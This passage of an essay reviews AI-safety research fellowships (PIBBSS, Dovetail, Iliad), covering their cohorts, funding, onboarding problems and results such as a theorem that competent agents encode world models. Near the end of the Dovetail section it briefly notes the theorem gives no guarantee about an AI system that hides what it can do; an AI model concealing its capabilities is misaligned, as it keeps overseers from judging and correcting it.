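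Some of the natural scientists still had difficulty applying their methods to alignment. One fellow reported that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and that some may not translate into anything useful. Other fellows impressed their mentors. One mentor, a longstanding alignment researcher, gave a fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in the field. By Yudkowsky's standards, this estimate is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it comes from someone with long experience of the problem, but it is still one mentor's guess about one person.

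The organisers thought the programme had led more fellows to move into AI risk research than it had in 2022. Some joined safety organisations or further training programmes, and others became affiliates, in a longer full-time research position that PIBBSS introduced in January 2024.

### London and the turn toward current AI

In 2024 PIBBSS moved the fellowship to LISA, a London office shared by AI safety researchers, where fellows worked for all three months. The cohort shrank to 12 fellows, including one part-time fellow and one journalist preparing to write about the field. The fellows were again more senior on average, and their work was closer to publication. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again.

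Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a neural network into many "features", each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. Studying features one at a time makes most sense if they occur independently. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of words would both be active on only 0.01%. Clarke found a heavy-tailed pattern, in which some features occur together far more often than they would if they were independent. A researcher who looks at such features separately may miss a concept that the network represents with several of them together.

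Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory. The theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It uses a quantity called free energy to weigh how well a model fits *n* data points against how complex it is:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + smaller terms

Here *L* is the average error at the best parameter settings, while λ and *m* describe the geometry around those settings. A model with a smaller λ is simpler in the relevant sense. Liokumovich derived some of the smaller terms, including the constant ones, which researchers usually leave unspecified. The organisers thought he might not have moved into this research without the fellowship.

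Clarke's project could succeed because there were networks to examine, and this was true of a larger share of the projects in 2024. By the organisers' descriptions, about five of the 18 projects in 2023 dealt directly with language models, compared with six of the 12 in 2024.

### Success or retreat?

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 but worried that it was moving toward mainstream interpretability. He valued it as a home for "weird ideas" that might matter a lot if alignment turns out to be unusually hard. He also thought it suited Connectors better than MATS did. MATS chooses people to fit its mentors' preferences and lasts ten weeks, whereas developing a Connector ideally takes 12 to 24 months. A PIBBSS fellowship lasts only three months, so this is a stronger argument for the affiliate positions than for the fellowship.

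One commenter under Kidd's essay doubted that such research would be useful even if alignment proved hard. The leading approaches depend on AI improving slowly enough for people to correct mistakes as they go. The commenter expected developers to keep using these easier approaches unless agent-foundations researchers produced compelling evidence of danger or an approach that worked better even when AI progress was slow.

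Ammann, who had stepped down from the leadership that June, replied that the first two years' concrete research had been somewhat disappointing. Many theoretical ideas had seemed compelling but led to nothing tangible, because nothing forced researchers to turn them into testable claims. Ammann still wanted theory to come first, but with some way to check it against real systems.

Ammann's example was Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics, which PIBBSS had supported. Computational mechanics is a theory, originally from physics, of what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Researchers can work out what a network should track and then look for it inside the trained network. If it isn't there, either the theory or its application to networks is wrong. Ammann admitted that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began supporting them,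 so the case is weaker evidence about starting a new agenda than about developing one.

The disagreement was partly about proportions. Ammann favoured giving 10–15% of fellowship places to empirical machine-learning projects, and worried that PIBBSS would lose something essential if the share rose above 20%. Joseph, a mentor who worked on interpretability, suggested 10–20%. He argued that a very selective programme such as MATS probably misses people with unusual backgrounds, who could bring new ideas to interpretability as well as to theory. He had also seen theorists and experimentalists help each other at a PIBBSS retreat.

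The 2024 cohort probably exceeded Ammann's limit. At least three of the 12 projects, or 25%, involved experiments with language models: one on cooperation between models, one on measuring what models believe as they reason, and Clarke's. The organisers seem to have noticed a problem, since they planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for 2025.

Conceptual work did continue. Magdalena Wache helped develop factored space models, a mathematical account of causation between levels of description. For example, the motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature, so it is unclear how to treat the two as separate causes. According to the *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Dovetail's fellows read the paper on these models together, a small sign that other conceptual researchers found it useful.

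PIBBSS therefore retreated only in part, and for a good reason. But the shift also supports Yudkowsky's point about feedback, because PIBBSS got more finished research after moving its scientists closer to work they already knew how to check. The number of papers would be a poor measure of whether the change helped conceptual research. Experimental projects produce papers more readily, as Altair observed, so a shift toward them should raise the count even if the conceptual work doesn't improve.

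### From PIBBSS to PrincInt

The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and kept the old name for the fellowship. It has also expanded. Columbia University's *Job Opportunity*, a March 2026 notice, advertises for a director to run two fellowships a year. PrincInt planned a joint research residency with Iliad and has offered two-year postdoctoral positions in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability. These positions are closer to the length Kidd thought Connectors need.

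After a summer 2026 cohort in London, PIBBSS scheduled its first winter fellowship for November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town, with about 20 researchers. Applicants did not need a project of their own, because the organisers would help them develop one during the interviews. PrincInt had already helped run a fellowship in Cape Town on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* credits the PIBBSS fellowship as a model for that earlier programme.

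PIBBSS now counts more than 73 alumni, 50 of them from the first three cohorts. Some have gone to Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard, and others have founded safety organisations. The announcement doesn't include figures for how many went to each or how many still do conceptual work.

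## Agent-foundations fellowships: Dovetail and Iliad

Agent-foundations projects were among the steadiest in PIBBSS's first cohort, but PIBBSS divided its places among many subjects, while Dovetail works only on agent foundations. Altair, whom Dovetail lists as a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar, started the Dovetail fellowship in late 2024, partly to see whether he could lead others in working on his own research agenda. The fellowship is therefore closer to an apprenticeship than to Refine, though Altair let fellows choose the projects that interested them most.

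### The first Dovetail cohort

Altair had $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow had worked with him on an AI Safety Camp project and got a place automatically. Some of the people he rejected had no particular interest in agent foundations, or had research interests too far from his own. Others knew too little mathematics, or were too advanced for him to help.

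According to Altair's retrospective, by mid-February 2025 the fellows had received about $24,000, at $25 an hour for roughly 1,000 hours of work. Just under $4,000 more had gone on a website, design, copy-editing and recorded talks. The fellows had written four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts whose ideas they had not yet formalised, but no papers.

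Altair encouraged explainers as a training method. Newcomers have to work through unfamiliar papers anyway, and writing an explanation shows them what they don't yet understand. It also prepares them to write up their own results, and good explanations are scarce because academic incentives favour papers that are hard to read. One of the posts, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, introduces a paper on why an agent that can reliably control an outcome should be expected to have a model of its world. It places the paper in a wider search for "selection theorems", which prove that any agent selected for some ability must have some other property. Alfred Harwood, who now leads Dovetail with Altair, has helped write a similar two-part explanation of a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd on how information helps a controller reduce disorder.

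Other Dovetail writing addresses obvious counterexamples to such theorems, such as a huge lookup table that lists the right action for every situation. The table could behave like an agent without having anything agent-like inside it. Dovetail observes in one post that once the table is large enough, implementing it takes a longer program than implementing a function that computes the actions. This gives some reason to expect that a system under pressure to be compact will compute its actions rather than look them up.

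### Three months to get started

The AI Safety Camp team had spent most of its three months getting up to speed. Altair had reason to expect the fellowship to go better, because he was paying people and they cared more about the subject. But the same thing happened, and he concluded that it takes about three months to bring people into the field.

The fellows were not working full time, however. A thousand hours shared among four people is 250 hours each, or about six weeks of full-time work. Dovetail said in later calls for applicants that people need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the field's concepts relate to its research problems. If the two estimates describe about the same amount of learning, as they may, a full-time programme could cover it in half the time. It would save less time if people also need weeks between conversations to absorb the ideas.

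Altair thought the lack of papers was mainly because agent foundations research is slow. He also thought that the explainers might have taken time away from new results, and that his own limited skill was partly to blame. He had produced no result in three years of research and could not keep up with four technical projects, even those he had assigned himself. Nearly all the anonymous feedback on his leadership was positive, but he gave it limited weight because he had seen people repeatedly attract funding and followers without making good use of either.

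The first cohort's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because all four fellows worked in the same slow field, under the same mentor, with the same encouragement to write explainers. The AI Safety Camp project doesn't help either, since Altair led that too. The best evidence against blaming the field alone is his remark that he could think of researchers who had produced comparable results in three months. Those researchers may have been better mentors, known more at the start, or picked easier problems.

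The choice of projects probably made things worse. Because Altair let people follow their interests, four fellows had four different projects. They collaborated less, and he found their work harder to follow, so he could help them less. Their weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, too brief for the fellows to understand one another's research. Altair later thought that some of them would have been just as happy on a different project, so he could have grouped them. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to each other after a few weeks. Both changes would be easy to make, unlike speeding up the field.

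### A theorem from the second cohort

Dovetail had a grant for its next cohort from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships for four to six people, some of which it might extend to a year. It paid promising applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours on a project proposal, so they began thinking about a problem before they joined. Fellows would meet two to five times a week and had to finish with a write-up, although Dovetail still expected actual results to take longer than ten weeks.

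One project it suggested was improving a theorem by Richens and colleagues. Their *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved that an observer can reconstruct an environment from the choices of an agent that is good at enough goals. The proof assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

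In both proofs, an agent chooses between getting a result at most *k* times in *n* tries and getting it more than *k* times. An observer uses these choices to infer *p*, the probability of the result. If the agent acts partly at random, its first action may not always commit it to the same goal. But when one goal is much more likely to succeed, a competent agent has to favour it, or it would fail too often. The observer can therefore infer *p* from the value of *k* at which the favoured goal changes.

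Competence here means that on every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any δ below one half, Cifuentes proved that the observer's estimate of *p* is wrong by at most

√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

If δ is 0.2 and *p* is one half, 100 tries guarantee an estimate within about 0.09, and 10,000 tries guarantee one within about 0.007. The method fails when δ reaches one half, because the agent can toss a coin every time and reveal nothing.

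The theorem holds even for an agent to which every state looks the same, which Cifuentes found somewhat counterintuitive. This is because these goals have no deadline, and in the environments the theorem covers, an agent wandering at random eventually reaches every state. The agent therefore only has to know *p* well enough to choose its first action well, and doesn't need to observe anything after that. The goals also concern the real states of the world, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. If they concerned only what the agent observes, it could do well without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

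Dovetail's call asked for a more plausible set of goals, and Cifuentes found a much smaller one for agents that never act at random. Each goal offers two alternatives, such as getting the result *r* times in a row or missing it *s* times in a row. If an agent is indifferent between one success and five straight misses, the probability of success, *p*, must equal (1 − *p*)⁵, so *p* is about 0.245. With enough comparisons like this, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

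This is an advance on the original theorem, but its use for oversight is limited. As *General agents contain world models* points out, such a theorem proves that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not how the agent uses it. Overseers who want to read the model still have to find it inside the neural network. The theorem also applies only to agents that try to achieve whatever goal they are given, so it offers no guarantee about a system that hides what it can do.

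Cifuentes joined in November 2025 and dated the paper 4 February 2026, about three months later. So a fellow can produce an agent-foundations paper in the time Altair had needed just to bring people up to speed. But this project started from a precise theorem, and its proof for randomised agents follows the same strategy as the original. Dovetail describes most of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that fellows must first find the right formal definitions, and Richens and colleagues had already done that part. The cohort also had a second mentor and more frequent meetings than the first cohort. One paper can't show which of these advantages mattered, but starting with a well-posed question seems most likely to have saved months.

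Other fellows chose work closer to the first cohort's. Dovetail scheduled talks for January and February 2026, including Léo Cymbalista's introduction to computational mechanics and Guillermo Martin's talk on the reward hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that maximising a reward signal can express any goal. The fellows' work overlapped more this time. Margot Stakenborg also worked on world models, and Cymbalista hoped to use computational mechanics to say when one process is modelling another.

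For summer 2026, Dovetail (2026) called world models a running theme of its research and offered applicants one-page descriptions of possible problems. It raised pay from the equivalent of about £17 an hour to £30, but its funder required fellows to be in the UK and to finish by mid-August. Dovetail still estimated that getting up to speed takes six weeks, which leaves four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. It now warned only that "big results" take longer.

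### Iliad separates teaching from research

Iliad began with more experienced people. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) announced a joint six-week pilot in London, from January to February 2026, for researchers at PhD or postdoctoral level in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Each would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, which was a realistic target for six weeks because a newcomer can write a good plan well before they have a result. Iliad would then help them seek funding for another 6 to 24 months.

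By March 2026 Iliad had turned the Residency into two programmes, which Udell and colleagues announced together. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long taught course, and the Iliad Fellowship offers three months of mentored research. Students who do very well in the Intensive have a better chance of getting into the Fellowship, so the course also works as a trial.

The first Intensive, in April 2026, had 16 students from 40 applicants. Iliad ran it over four weeks as 20 one-day modules, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. The modules mixed lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and some programming. Students got $5,000 toward travel and housing.

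*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes a course with one day on agent foundations. Most of the course covers the theory of deep learning, interpretability and possible safety guarantees, with further days on idealised agents and world models. The agent-foundations day includes logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. It also covers the Löbian obstacle, a problem in logic that makes it hard for an AI system to prove that a successor that reasons the same way is safe to trust. A student can learn about these ideas in a day but is unlikely to be ready to extend them.

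The organisers reported that participants liked the April course and recommended it, but that the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics did not convince everyone. Publishing the materials also let readers correct them. They stated that any agent which reliably avoids self-defeating trades must act as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. One commenter pointed out that an agent can refuse losing trades without being able to rank every pair of options, and another agreed. Students who learn the field this quickly could easily absorb a disputed claim as background knowledge, which is the danger Shimi saw in introductory courses.

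### Does a course solve the onboarding problem?

The Intensive provides about 130 hours of learning, roughly half the hours each of Dovetail's first fellows was paid for. It is also much broader than Dovetail's onboarding, so someone who completed it would still need time to learn the background to a particular agent-foundations problem. But the course saves mentors' time, because a lecturer can teach singular learning theory to 16 people at once, whereas Altair had to help four people through four sets of background reading.

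Such a course is expensive to set up. Around 20 people contributed to the materials, and support for 16 students at $5,000 each comes to $80,000, more than Altair's entire first grant. But other programmes can now use the materials for free. A commenter on Iliad's course materials reported adding them to the recommended reading list for the newest Dovetail fellowship, and said people there really liked them.

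In practice, teaching and research are less cleanly divided. The Fellowship that started in September 2026 ran alongside an Intensive for its first month, and Udell and colleagues invited fellows to drop in on the lectures. A fellow who attended all of them would have about two months left for research. That is still better than at Dovetail, but only people who take the course first get the full benefit.

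### Short timelines and mathematical strength

Iliad then added the three further Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, reasoning that timelines are short, so the sooner people join the field, the better (Iliad, 2026). Shimi had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that training successors makes most sense when there is plenty of time. Which of them is right depends on how soon new people become useful. Recruiting in October rather than the following spring is worthwhile for someone who can extend an existing theorem after three months, but someone who needs several years to develop a research agenda may be too late to help either way.

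Iliad also needs mentors to expand. The new cohorts last 11 to 14 weeks, and according to the published dates, all four autumn cohorts overlap in the first days of December. If Iliad can't find enough good mentors, its fellows could end up with supervisors who can't follow their work, as Altair's did.

For its autumn programmes, Iliad said it would select on "estimated mathematical strength", though its application form also asked about motivation and career plans. The mathematical requirement was not very high at first. An organiser told one applicant, who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and studied some linear algebra and real analysis independently, that this would probably have been enough for the April Intensive. When someone else asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based coursework would be enough, the answer was yes, and "Claude [Anthropic's AI model] can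 fill in the rest", followed by a smiley. Though lighthearted, the reply suggests that applicants didn't need to know all the relevant mathematics beforehand.

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and write proofs that a computer can check. In early 2025 Altair tried to hire contractors to put two known theorems into Lean, a language for such proofs, but gave up because of the likely cost. Fellows can now hand over much more of this work to AI. AI helps less with the "pre-mathematical" part, choosing definitions that fit real AI systems. Selecting for mathematical strength could therefore favour the skill that AI can most easily supply. Iliad's criterion may still be sensible if strong mathematicians are also better at noticing when a definition is wrong. Fellows who rely on AI-written proofs will also need to understand what those proofs establish.
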